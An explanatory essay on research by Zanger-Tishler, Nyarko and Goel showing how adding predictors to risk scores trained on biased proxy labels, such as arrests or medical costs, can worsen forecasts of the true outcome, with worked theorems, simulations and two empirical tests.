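# Julian Nyarko on risk scores, label bias and the choice of predictors

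## The paper and the problem of biased outcome labels

A risk score estimates how likely a bad event is, such as a defendant committing another crime or a borrower failing to repay a loan. Algorithms compute many of these scores from past records. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) showed in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding information about a person can make the scores worse, although many people who build them believe it can only help. The records often contain only a stand-in for the outcome that matters, such as arrests in place of crimes. Extra information can then improve the forecast of the stand-in while making the forecast of the real outcome worse.

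The paper's everyday example involves two people with the same arrest record, whom I'll call Ana and Ben. Police patrol Ana's neighbourhood heavily and seldom visit Ben's, and we assume that where people live has little effect on how much crime they commit. Ana probably committed fewer offences than Ben to get the same record, so she is probably less likely to offend in future. But police are also more likely to catch her if she does, so an algorithm that predicts arrests and has both addresses will give her the higher score. A judge who reads that score as a prediction of crime will wrongly conclude that Ana is the greater risk. Without the addresses, the algorithm gives them equal scores, which is still wrong, but less so.

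Suppose, for example, that police make an arrest for one in two offences on Ana's streets and one in ten on Ben's, and that each has two past arrests. Ana has then probably committed about four offences and Ben about twenty. Extreme records tend to be followed by ones closer to the average, so suppose Ana later commits five offences and Ben eight. Ana can expect 2.5 arrests and Ben 0.8, so she would have about three times as many arrests even though he commits more crime.

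### Risk scores and the records behind them

In criminal justice, "risk assessment" usually means a statistical estimate of whether a person will commit a future crime, as Mayson explains in the Yale Law Journal. American courts and prisons have used some form of risk assessment since at least the 1930s, according to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained*, but for decades they relied on the judgment of a psychologist, social worker or probation officer. Statistical versions range from ordinary regression to modern machine learning.

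All of these tools need data on past cases. Berk (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement*, describes the usual procedure. An analyst collects training data, which contain each person's predictors (such as age or number of past arrests) and the outcome to forecast. The algorithm finds how the predictors are related to the outcome. The analyst then checks its forecasts against cases held back from the training, and if they are good enough, the tool can be used on people whose outcomes are not yet known.

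Richard Berk, a statistician and criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, built such a tool for Philadelphia's probation and parole service. According to the Penn Gazette, he gathered data on 30,000 probationers and parolees who had been free for at least two years, and fitted random combinations of variables to whether each person had since been charged with homicide. A homicide charge is a reasonable outcome to forecast, and the courts have a record of it, but it is different from whether the person killed anyone.

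Risk scores can seriously affect the people they rate. A judge may use one to decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. The New York Times interviewed a 30-year-old man who learned from the reporter that an algorithm had tagged him as high risk. Outside the courts, banks score loan applicants, colleges score applicants on their chance of dropping out, and health systems score patients to decide who gets the limited places in extra-care programmes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also list child-abuse screening, money-laundering detection and the allocation of kidneys for transplant.

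### True labels, proxy labels and label bias

An algorithm's label is the outcome it is trained to predict. The true label, Y, is the outcome the decision-maker cares about, such as future crime for a judge or medical need for a health system. The proxy label, Y′, is the recorded outcome used in its place for training, such as arrest or medical spending. Label bias is systematic error in the proxy as a measure of the true label.

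It matters that the error is systematic. For example, one faulty blood-pressure cuff might read a little high or a little low regardless of the patient, while another reads low on patients with thin arms. Over thousands of patients, the first cuff's errors average out, and a model trained on its readings ends up close to one trained on true readings. The second cuff's errors don't average out, because they depend on a feature of the patient. If a model trained on those readings uses arm size as a predictor, it will make thin-armed patients' blood pressure look healthier than it is.

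The algebra is short. Write X for the predictors a model already has, Z for a further one that an analyst might add, and U for the error in the label, so that Y′ = Y + U. A well-trained model estimates the average of Y′ among people who share the same X and Z, and that average splits in two:

E[Y′ | X, Z] = E[Y | X, Z] + E[U | X, Z]

The first term on the right is the forecast the decision-maker wants. If U averages zero and is unrelated to anything about the person, the second term is zero and the proxy does no harm. If U varies with Z, adding Z to the model brings in information about both Y and the error, and training cannot separate the two.

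Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel seem to have made this point more precise between versions. Their 2023 preprint, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, defined label bias simply as measurement error in the outcome, while the journal version has "systematic measurement error". The later wording is right, since both versions include a proof that the usual case for more information still holds when the noise is additive and independent.

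There is decent evidence that the error in arrest data is systematic. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle by Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst, who used surveys and street observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. The police had concentrated their resources in certain parts of the city, and Black people who delivered drugs there faced higher arrest rates than white people who did the same. Cai and colleagues, including Goel, measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that the rate of speeding tickets still differed between neighbourhoods after they adjusted for speeding.

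Zanger-Tishler and colleagues go further and describe label bias as present in "virtually all real-world scenarios" in which people use algorithms. They give no count to support this claim, which is probably too strong. A bank that wants to predict whether a borrower will miss payments has records of missed payments, which measure that outcome almost exactly. The claim does fit predictions of crime and medical need.

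### The kitchen-sink argument

The paper criticizes the view that a model should be given every available predictor, which takes its name from the phrase "everything but the kitchen sink." The view has serious defenders and a good argument behind it. A new predictor improves the forecast if it contains information about the outcome, and nobody has to explain why it works. Otherwise, the algorithm gives it no weight and the forecast stays the same.

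Berk is the view's best-known defender in criminal justice. In an interview excerpted in Simply Statistics' *Statistical Crime Fighter* (2012), he said he would use sun spots or shoe size if he could, because an algorithm with enough predictors "finds things that you wouldn't anticipate". In Philadelphia, for example, parole officers were surprised to learn that the offence behind a person's sentence, whether murder or simple drug possession, did not predict later violence, while the age at first offence predicted it far better. An analyst who had picked predictors by professional intuition might have assumed the opposite. In *Some Important Background Material*, a chapter of a book on machine-learning risk assessment, Berk (2019) is accordingly unenthusiastic about social theory as a guide. Everyone agrees that age matters for crime, but the proposed reasons range from hormones to marriage,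 and a forecaster doesn't need to choose among them.

The most careful version comes from a dispute in health economics. Several common medical risk calculators ask for the patient's race, and since 2020 a number of doctors and institutions have pressed to remove the question. In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, the economist Charles Manski (2021) argued that removing race would harm patients of all races because it discards predictive information. Some of the critics had asked for a plausible causal mechanism before a calculator could use race. Manski replied that risk assessment needs only association. A family history of breast cancer may predict the disease because relatives share genes or because they share surroundings, and a doctor can use it without knowing which.

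Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022) proved this in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, the draft of an article that appeared in 2023. In an example with invented numbers, a treatment's side effects reduce every patient's well-being by 1 unit, but the treatment saves 10 units in each patient who would otherwise fall ill, so it is worth giving when the risk of illness is above 10%. In a group of patients who look alike on the usual predictors, 12% will fall ill. A doctor who knows only this treats everyone, for an average gain of 10 × 0.12 − 1 = 0.2 units. If a new predictor splits the group into halves with risks of 20% and 4%, the doctor treats only the high-risk half, who gain an average of 1 unit each, and the average gain across the whole group rises to 0.5 units. If the risks were 13% and 11% instead, the doctor would still treat everyone and the average gain would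 stay at 0.2 units.

The general result, which follows from Jensen's inequality, is that picking the best treatment within each subgroup and then averaging can never do worse than picking one treatment for the whole group. Briggs (2022), in *Healing the past, reimagining the present, investing in the future*, objected that race differs from other predictors because it stands in for a complex mix of social and economic causes, but conceded that the central claim about using every associated variable was "difficult to refute".

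The proof is fine, but it assumes that the outcome accurately measures the health state on which the patient's welfare depends, and is not a proxy for it. Manski and colleagues state this assumption openly.

If we drop that condition from the example, the figures of 20% and 4% become rates of *recorded* illness. The true rate is 20% in both halves, but patients in one half seldom see a doctor, and four in five of their illnesses go unrecorded. Without the new predictor, the doctor sees a recorded rate of 12%, treats everyone, and achieves an average gain of 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1 unit. With it, the doctor doesn't treat the half with the 4% recorded rate, and the average gain falls to 0.5. The new predictor therefore does harm here, although it helped in the original version of the example and the records are identical in both.

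Label bias is a different problem from overfitting, the usual reason for leaving predictors out. With too little data, a model can fit chance patterns, and useless predictors make this more likely. Larger samples and held-back test cases address overfitting but not label bias. The test cases carry the same faulty label as the training data, so a model that is worse at predicting the true outcome can score better on them.

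The defenders would already have known about the general problem. Berk writes that an arresting charge may fit poorly with what the person did, and that such errors carry forward into the results. He treats this as a fault in the data, not the algorithm. Manski quotes the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues warn at length about biased proxies. They advise readers to "focus on the target variable the algorithm is predicting" and worry less about the inputs, since an algorithm with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs. That is sound advice for anyone who can change the target, but a county that has arrest records and no way of observing crime can't change it, and still has to choose the inputs.

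The defenders have not changed their position much since. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), which appeared after *Science Advances* had published the case against that position, repeated that the lack of an established causal link does not affect whether race is an informative predictor of illness. That is still correct when the label is accurate.

### The authors and their contribution

Julian Nyarko is a professor at Stanford Law School and, according to Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024), an associate director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI. His co-authors are Michael Zanger-Tishler, who works in sociology and social policy at Harvard University, and Sharad Goel, who is at the Harvard Kennedy School. Their contribution statement credits all three with every aspect of the paper, so no part of it can be attributed to Nyarko alone.

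They released the preprint in May 2023 and submitted the paper to *Science Advances* on the 21st of that month. The journal published it on 29 March 2024 without the "and" before "everything" in the title, and restored the word on 9 April. The preprint stated that the need for a theory of how the data arose removes "one of the most important differentiators between prediction and causal inference". The published version makes the weaker claim that such a theory matters for prediction too.

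Before this paper, social science research on measurement error had mostly dealt with the explanatory variables in causal studies. Errors in the outcome received less attention, and the authors suggest this may be because social scientists often assumed those errors were random, which would leave causal estimates unbiased. Computer scientists had shown that when the errors are not random, a model can predict a proxy well but the true label badly, and that label bias can make a model less fair. Obermeyer and others had found that training on the true label, when researchers can collect it, improves both accuracy and racial equity.

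That earlier work mostly concerned the choice of label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues take the faulty label as given and ask which predictors to use with it. Their answer is to leave a predictor out if, among people alike on everything else in the model, it rises with the proxy and falls with the true label, or the reverse. An analyst can check the predictor's relationship with the proxy in the data, but usually has to judge its relationship with the true label from knowledge of how the police make arrests, or of who goes to the doctor.

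## When leaving out a predictor improves accuracy: the theorem and a simulated example

The rule for leaving out a predictor comes from a theorem about two models trained on the same proxy label. The simple model uses a set of predictors, X. The complex model uses X and one or more extra predictors, Z. The theorem assumes that each model predicts the proxy as well as its predictors allow, so a person's score is the average of Y′ among everyone who shares those predictors. Write S for the simple model's score and C for the complex model's:

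S = E[Y′ | X]

C = E[Y′ | X, Z]

### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues gives the difference between the two models' squared errors on the true label, Y:

E[(C − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] = {E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]} − 2 × E[Cov(C, Y | X)]

If the left-hand side is positive, adding Z has made the forecasts of the true label worse.

The part in curly brackets is the proxy variance that Z explains. For example, suppose that future arrests have a variance of 10 among people with the same age and record, and a variance of 7 among those who also live in the same kind of neighbourhood. Neighbourhood explains the difference, 3. This quantity can't be negative, and it equals the amount by which Z reduces the squared error on the proxy, so adding predictors looks harmless to someone who checks only the proxy. But it adds to the error on the true label, because Z spreads the scores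 out, and any spread that doesn't match differences in the true label makes the scores less accurate.

The covariance in the final term, Cov(C, Y | X), is positive if, among people who are alike on X, those with higher complex scores also tend to have higher values of Y. If the label is accurate, this covariance equals the variance that Z explains, so the total is 3 − 2 × 3 = −3 and adding neighbourhood improves accuracy. If the complex scores are unrelated to Y among such people, the total is 3 − 0 = 3 and adding neighbourhood reduces accuracy. If the covariance is −1, the total is 3 + 2 = 5 and accuracy falls further.

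The proof is short. Let D = C − S be the adjustment that Z makes to a person's score. Among people with the same X, the complex scores average out to the simple score, so D averages zero. Since C − Y = (S − Y) + D, squaring gives

(C − Y)² = (S − Y)² + D² + 2DS − 2DY

Averaging each term completes the proof. The average of D² is the proxy variance that Z explains. The average of DS is zero, because everyone with the same X has the same S, and D averages zero among them. The average of DY is the conditional covariance between C and Y. The paper's supplement expands the two squared errors separately and reaches the same equation.

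The proof requires both labels to have finite variance, but no particular relationship between them. In their preprint, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had proved only that the simple model is at least as good when the conditional covariance is zero or negative. The published equation also covers positive covariances, where leaving out a predictor can still help.

The theorem describes ideal scores, which a model could reach only with unlimited data. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) checked whether the equation also describes models trained on limited data. They treated admissions officers' scores for 1,112 applications to a master's programme as the true label, and made a biased proxy by raising men's scores and lowering women's. One model used 396 measures that the officers considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses.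 A kitchen-sink model also used about 1,000 numbers that mostly encoded the text of the application. The kitchen-sink model predicted the biased scores more accurately but the original scores less accurately, and the gap in squared error was close to what the theorem predicts.

### The opposite-signs rule

Corollary 1 replaces the model's score with the predictor itself, because it is hard to guess how scores vary with an outcome that nobody has recorded. Suppose that Z is a single predictor, that the complex score is linear in it, so C = f(X) + cZ for some constant c, and that the two models give different scores. Then the simple model has the smaller error on Y if Z's average conditional covariance with Y is zero, or has the opposite sign to its average conditional covariance with Y′.

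The reason is that c comes from the proxy. If Z rises with arrests among people with the same X, c is positive, and the model raises the scores of people with high Z. If those people in fact commit less crime, the model has moved their scores in the wrong direction.

The linearity assumption holds when Y′, X and Z are jointly normal, but it can easily fail otherwise. For example, living in a heavily policed area might raise a 20-year-old's arrest risk more than a 60-year-old's, and c would then depend on age. The preprint's version of the corollary allowed for this but required the signs to be opposite at every value of X, while the published version requires them to be opposite only on average. Theorem 1 itself doesn't require linearity.

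Under Proposition 1, the kitchen-sink approach is right when the error in the label, U, is independent of X and Z. The error doesn't have to average zero, because a nonzero average adds the same constant to both models' scores. If a clerk's mistake added two arrests to everyone's future record, both models would predict two too many, and the complex model would still be at least as good as the simple one.

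### A model of neighbourhood, behaviour and arrest

To show that the opposite-signs case can arise from ordinary assumptions, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues built a model with five variables. Z is how heavily police patrol a person's neighbourhood. B₀ and B₁ are the person's criminal behaviour in the past and the future, and A₀ and A₁ are the person's arrests in the same two periods. Future behaviour is the true label and future arrests are the proxy. The equations are:

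B₀ = βZ + noise

B₁ = βZ + noise

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + noise

A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + noise

- α is the direct effect of policing on arrests, for people who behave in the same way.
- β is the link between neighbourhood and behaviour.
- γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests.
- δ is the covariance between the noise in past behaviour and the noise in future behaviour. A positive δ means that people who offended more than their neighbours in the past tend to do so again.

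All four are zero or more. Every variable follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a value of 1 for arrests means one standard deviation above average.

This model is a great simplification. An arrest has no effect on later behaviour, for instance, so there is no deterrence and no one loses a job after going to jail. But simple models are useful for seeing how a bias arises. Pearl's *Linear Models* shows that a diagram and a few lines of algebra are enough to explain many of the puzzles in causal analysis.

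One of those puzzles is the collider, a variable that two others cause. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose ear infections and throat infections are unrelated in the general population. They are related among the clinic's patients, because a patient without an ear infection must have come for another reason and so is more likely to have a throat infection.

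Past arrests are a collider in the same way, because both policing and past behaviour cause them. Suppose that β is zero, so that people in heavily policed areas behave no differently on average from anyone else. Among people with the *same* number of past arrests, those from heavily policed areas will still tend to have committed fewer offences, as Ana probably had, and to commit fewer in future. The supplement gives the size of this effect when β is zero:

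Cov(B₁, Z | A₀) = −αγδ

All three parameters are necessary, because the covariance would be zero if policing had no direct effect on arrests, if behaviour had no effect on them, or if past behaviour carried no information about future behaviour. Among people with the same record, however, neighbourhood is positively correlated with future *arrests*. The two relationships therefore have opposite signs, and Corollary 1 implies that the model should leave neighbourhood out.

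### When neighbourhood has no link with behaviour

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated the model with α = γ = δ = 0.4 and plotted the errors for a range of values of β. They didn't list the numbers, but the formulas in the supplement make them easy to calculate. The covariance between two variables is the sum of the products of the weights along each path of arrows connecting them, excluding paths on which two arrows meet head to head. When β = 0, past arrests have a covariance of 0.4 with neighbourhood, α² + γ²δ = 0.224 with future arrests, and γδ = 0.16 with future behaviour.

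Ordinary regression on future arrests then gives these two models:

Simple: 0.22 × past arrests

Complex: 0.08 × past arrests + 0.37 × neighbourhood

The complex model puts most of its weight on neighbourhood, which predicts arrests well. Its root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of the typical size of its mistakes, is 0.914 on arrests, compared with 0.975 for the simple model.

The simple model has an RMSE of 0.989 in predicting behaviour, and the complex model has an RMSE of 1.068. Giving everyone the average score would have an RMSE of exactly 1, so the complex model is worse than no model. Under Theorem 1, the 0.115 of the variance in arrests that neighbourhood explains is added to the squared error on behaviour, and the negative covariance adds another 0.047. The complex model's squared error is therefore 0.162 higher than the simple model's.

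A model trained on actual behaviour would use neighbourhood too:

Trained on behaviour: 0.19 × past arrests − 0.08 × neighbourhood

So the information has some value for predicting crime, but training on arrests gives it a positive weight when it should have a negative one.

To see the effect on individual scores, suppose that Ana and Ben both have past arrests one standard deviation above average, and that policing is one standard deviation above average on Ana's streets and one below on Ben's. Their expected future behaviour is 0.11 for Ana and 0.27 for Ben. The simple model gives both 0.22. The complex model gives Ana 0.45 and Ben −0.29, so it rates Ben as safer than the average person even though he is more likely than Ana to offend.

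*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) helps explain why the damage from including neighbourhood is so much larger than the potential benefit. It shows that a linear model trained on a proxy has at least the error of the same model trained on the true label, plus a penalty for having the wrong weights. In this example, knowing the neighbourhood lowers the best achievable squared error on behaviour only from 0.974 to 0.970, but raises the penalty from 0.004 to 0.171. The simple model also has a slightly wrong weight, but it has no direct way to absorb the effect of policing.

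Leaving out neighbourhood doesn't make the scores fair to people in heavily policed areas. The simple model still relies on past arrests, which policing has inflated. For each standard deviation of extra policing, it overestimates future behaviour by an average of 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 for the complex model. Mikhaeil and colleagues also found in their own simulation of this example that both models' errors vary with neighbourhood, and they proposed a measurement model as a remedy.

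### When neighbourhood does predict behaviour

The assumption that β is zero is hard to defend as a description of a real city. Police tend to patrol more where there is more crime, and many people would expect neighbourhood to have at least some link with behaviour. The same formulas give the errors for larger values of β:

| β | RMSE on arrests, simple | RMSE on arrests, complex | RMSE on behaviour, simple | RMSE on behaviour, complex |
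|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.975 | 0.914 | 0.989 | 1.068 |
| 0.2 | 0.956 | 0.874 | 0.967 | 1.009 |
| 0.4 | 0.926 | 0.825 | 0.923 | 0.917 |
| 0.6 | 0.881 | 0.764 | 0.842 | 0.783 |

The complex model always predicts arrests better. The simple model predicts behaviour better until β reaches about 0.38; the maximum under these settings is about 0.77. The opposite-signs rule applies only up to about 0.09, because above that neighbourhood is positively correlated with both arrests and behaviour among people with the same record. Between about 0.09 and 0.38, leaving neighbourhood out still predicts behaviour better, even though the rule doesn't apply.

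A condition that covers these cases follows from Theorem 1, although the paper doesn't state it. Keep the assumption that C = f(X) + cZ, and let v be the average variance of Z among people alike on X. Write k′ for Z's average conditional covariance with the proxy and k for its average conditional covariance with the true label. If k′ is negative, reverse the scale of Z so that k′ and c are positive. The proxy variance that Z explains is c²v. Since k′ = cv, this equals ck′. The average covariance between C and Y is ck. Theorem 1 then becomes:

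Change in squared error from adding Z = ck′ − 2ck = c(k′ − 2k)

This is positive exactly when k is less than half k′. So in the linear case, leaving out a predictor improves accuracy if and only if its conditional covariance with the true label is less than half its conditional covariance with the proxy. Opposite signs are sufficient but not necessary.

To see where the one-half comes from, let b = k/v be the weight that Z should have for predicting Y, and let c be the weight the complex model gives it. Leaving Z out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, which is closer to b than c is whenever b is less than half of c. In the row of the table for β = 0.2, k is 0.077 and k′ is 0.339, so neighbourhood should have a small positive weight, but the complex model gives it more than four times that.

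The condition also shows that missing records don't cause this problem by themselves. Suppose police made an arrest for one in ten crimes everywhere. Neighbourhood's covariance with arrests would then be a tenth of its covariance with crime, so k would be ten times k′, far above the one-half threshold. Adding neighbourhood would help, even though the records missed 90% of offences. The harm arises when the chance of arrest differs between places, as research on drug arrests in Seattle suggests.

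Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe the general pattern as "largely invariant" to the choice of 0.4 for the other parameters. They are right about the direction, since the simple model always predicts behaviour better when β is zero and policing has any direct effect on arrests. But the size of its advantage varies a lot. If α is 0.1 instead of 0.4, the simple model is better only until β reaches about 0.08, and even at β = 0 the difference is small, with an RMSE of 0.991 against 0.997.

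These parameters are illustrative and were not estimated from arrest records. The theorem proves that an extra predictor can make predictions less accurate, and the simulation shows that uneven policing and a weak link between neighbourhood and crime are enough to cause this. Neither establishes how many of the risk scores now in use have the problem. For a particular score, an analyst can calculate k′ from the records and then judge whether k is likely to be less than half of k′. This is harder than judging whether k is negative, because it depends on the size of a relationship that nobody has measured.

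## Two tests on data: felony arrests and health care

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested their argument on data about felony arrests and health care. The arrest data don't record the true label, so they simulated it and showed how the better choice of predictors depends on what they assumed about it. The health care data include patients' later illnesses, a reasonable measure of the true label, as well as their spending, so they could check which model found more of the sick patients.

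### Felony arrests with simulated crime

The felony data cover people arrested in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues kept the 25,918 cases in which the records gave the person's race as Black or non-Hispanic white. Both of their models predict rearrest, and neither uses race. The simple model uses age and the number of past arrests, like many tools courts already have. The complex model also uses whether the arrest took place in a "high policing" area, a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests.

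The rearrests are real, but the records don't show who committed another crime. The researchers therefore gave each person a simulated chance of offending:

Pr(B₁ = 1) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + A₀/2 + ρZ)

B₁ is 1 if the person commits a future offence and 0 otherwise. A₀ is the number of past arrests, and Z is 1 if the arrest was in a high-policing area and 0 otherwise. The function logit⁻¹(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The intercept and the weights on age and past arrests are close to those from a regression of actual rearrests on the same two predictors. The parameter ρ is the assumed relationship between the area and future crime among people with the same age and number of past arrests.

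For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the terms other than ρZ add up to −1 − 0.3 + 1 = −0.3, which gives a 43% chance of offending if the arrest was outside a high-policing area. If the arrest was inside one, the chance is 21% when ρ = −1, 43% when ρ = 0 and 67% when ρ = +1.

An area can have a negative ρ even if it has slightly more crime overall than others, because heavier policing can make ρ negative among people with the same record, as with Ana and Ben. The 2023 preprint blurred this distinction by calling ρ the "impact" of neighbourhood on criminal behaviour, and the published version corrected the description.

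Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared the models by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who offended than to a random person who didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%. They found that the simple model has the higher AUC when ρ is negative, and the complex model does when ρ is sufficiently positive. For ρ from −2 to 2, the AUCs lie roughly between 68% and 74%, so the choice of model changes the AUC by a few percentage points.

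The one-half condition from the linear case helps explain why a slightly positive ρ isn't enough for the complex model to perform better. It suggests that the models would perform about equally when ρ is half the weight learned from arrests, although AUC may not follow that condition exactly.

This is a sensitivity analysis, because the researchers chose the values of ρ and could not estimate them from the county's data. The simulation also assumes that age and past arrests predict crime about the same way they predict arrest, so the area is the only predictor that can relate to crime and arrest very differently.

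The area marker also has a problem. It identifies districts with many *arrests*, which may be due to many officers or a lot of crime. If the cause is crime, there is less reason to expect a negative ρ.

### How well arrests measure behaviour

A negative ρ is plausible if police in high-arrest districts are more likely to make an arrest for the same offence and crime itself differs little between districts. The evidence on this varies by type of crime.

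Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite drug dealing in Seattle as one case. In *Race, Drugs, and Policing*, Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst (2006) compared police reports of all drug delivery arrests from January 1999 to April 2001 with evidence on who was delivering drugs, including a survey of people at needle exchanges and observation of two open-air drug markets. Black people made up 64% of those arrested. The police's priorities included crack cocaine, outdoor sales and racially mixed parts of the city, and neither crime rates nor calls for police help explained them.

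*Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle* (Beckett 2004), an earlier report on the same arrests, describes the survey. Over two weeks, surveyors at five needle exchange sites asked clients the race of the person who had supplied their drugs, and most said that person was white. Only about 47% of clients agreed to take part, and the survey probably under-represented people who could afford to buy needles. A public defenders' project commissioned the report for use in a court case, which is a reason for some caution, although Beckett says its conclusions rest on an independent review of the evidence.

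The report also only partly supports the idea that location was the main cause. Crack was involved in about a third of Seattle's outdoor drug transactions but in over 74% of the arrests from planned operations such as undercover purchases. Beckett considered this focus on crack a leading cause of the racial disparity. She thought the police's neglect of mostly white outdoor heroin markets also contributed, but that the concentration of resources in one precinct was not a primary cause.

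Other criminologists later disputed the Seattle findings. They used drug-related calls to the police as the benchmark and found that Black people were not over-represented among arrestees in two of the city's drug markets. Beckett replied that fewer than 5% of such calls led to an arrest, which makes the calls a poor measure of who is at risk of arrest.

Speeding is easier to measure. Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, used the location and speed of 270,000 drivers on about 25 million trips in ten US cities. For each police beat, they calculated the share of driving time that people spent at least 15 km/h over the limit, and compared it with records of nearly 800,000 speeding stops. (Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe these as tickets, but the data are on stops.)

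In each city, places with 10% of the residents had between 56% and 76% of the speeding stops. The amount of speeding had almost no correlation with a beat's racial makeup. But after adjusting for driving behaviour, a beat where 75% of residents were non-white had on average about 20% more stops than a beat where 75% were white. The difference varied widely between cities. The coefficients imply that the mostly non-white beat would have nearly three times as many stops as the mostly white one in Mesa, Arizona, but about 45% fewer in Houston.

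So the chance of a stop for the same driving depends on place. But Cai and colleagues also found more enforcement where there was more speeding. Their estimate implies that a beat with speeding one standard deviation above its city's average had about 70% more stops, other things equal. Even for speeding, it would be wrong to assume that behaviour is the same in heavily policed places as elsewhere.

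Violent crime seems to be different again. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) analysed about 3.5 million violent offences that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. They included only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. Police arrested the offender in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was large for robbery (36% against 19%) and small for murder (73% against 67%).

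Much of the gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, where 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, 26% of those assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, where 57% of the offenders were Black, 54% of the assaults did. Within each of these places, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Across most states, police agencies with larger shares of Black offenders tended to have lower arrest rates, even though they tended to have more officers per resident and higher crime rates.

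This weakens the argument that ρ is negative. If the same pattern holds between districts in the felony study's county, violent offenders in high-crime districts are less likely to be arrested and have probably committed more violence than their records show. Then ρ would probably be positive for violent crime, and a model that used the area might predict it better. The comparison between cities may not carry over to districts that share a police force, but it shows that a large police presence doesn't always mean a high chance of arrest for each offence.

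Some evidence also suggests that arrests measure serious offending fairly well. Fogliato and colleagues describe work by Beck and Blumstein (2018), who concluded that arrest statistics for violent crime could be an almost racially unbiased measure of involvement in it. The racial makeup of violent offenders, as victims describe them, roughly matches that of the people police arrest for violence. Police also have less discretion over arrests for violent crimes than for minor ones.

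Fogliato and colleagues reply that a match in the overall proportions doesn't mean that each offender faces the same chance of arrest. Differences between Memphis and Nashville could average out in national figures and still distort a model's scores for people from both cities. Fogliato and colleagues' own data are also incomplete, because victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. Differences in how agencies record crimes might also explain some of the variation in arrest rates.

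A negative ρ is reasonably plausible for drug offences, where police largely choose where to look, but harder to defend for violence. The felony study uses one value of ρ for all crime, so it can't reflect this difference. A court that mainly wants to prevent violence should be wary of a conclusion that depends on the pattern of drug arrests.

### An algorithm that predicted spending

The health-care study starts from a well-known case of label bias in how health systems choose patients for extra-care programmes. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used commercial algorithm that predicted medical costs as a stand-in for need. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

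Cost is an imperfect proxy for sickness. Sick people generally cost more to treat, but health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. The algorithm could therefore predict costs well and still underestimate how sick Black patients were. The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Among patients the algorithm rated as very high risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

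Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They proposed changing the label. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the new version reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. A 2025 study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, revisited the cost example with a different measure of bias. The gap between high-risk Black and white patients disappeared when predicted chronic conditions replaced predicted costs.

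### Keeping the spending label and removing predictors

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues asked what a health system could do if it had to keep predicting costs. They trained two models to predict future medical costs, using data that Obermeyer's team had released. The complex model used all 150 available predictors, covering current health, past costs, age, sex and race. The simple model used only the 128 measures of current health.

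They then ranked patients by each model's score and simulated enrolling those at the top, for a range of programme sizes up to about 20,000 places. They counted patients with at least three chronic diseases in the following year as high-needs. At every programme size, the simple model enrolled more high-needs patients and more Black patients.

For example, suppose two patients have the same diagnoses. One visits specialists often and cost $10,000 last year. The other lives far from a clinic and cost $2,000. The first will probably cost more next year too, so a model that uses past costs gives that patient the higher score. Some of the difference may reflect more severe illness, but some of it comes from access to care. The simple model doesn't use past spending, so it gives both patients the same score. It still predicts costs, but it does so from illness.

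The health study provides stronger evidence than the felony study because its result could have favoured either model. Past spending might have contained enough information about severity to make the complex model better at finding sick patients. In the felony study, the researchers' choice of ρ largely determined which model would perform better. The health study also measures success by the number of sick patients who get a place, which is closer to a programme's goal than average error is.

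However, the released data are synthetic. To protect patients' privacy, Obermeyer's team generated artificial values with synthpop, a program designed to preserve the relationships between variables. According to the preprint, the synthetic variables have the same conditional distributions as the originals, but according to the published paper, they only approximate them. How well the synthetic data preserve these relationships matters because the result depends on them, for example on the relationship between past spending and later illness among patients with the same current health. Repeating the analysis on the original records would show whether the synthetic data changed the result.

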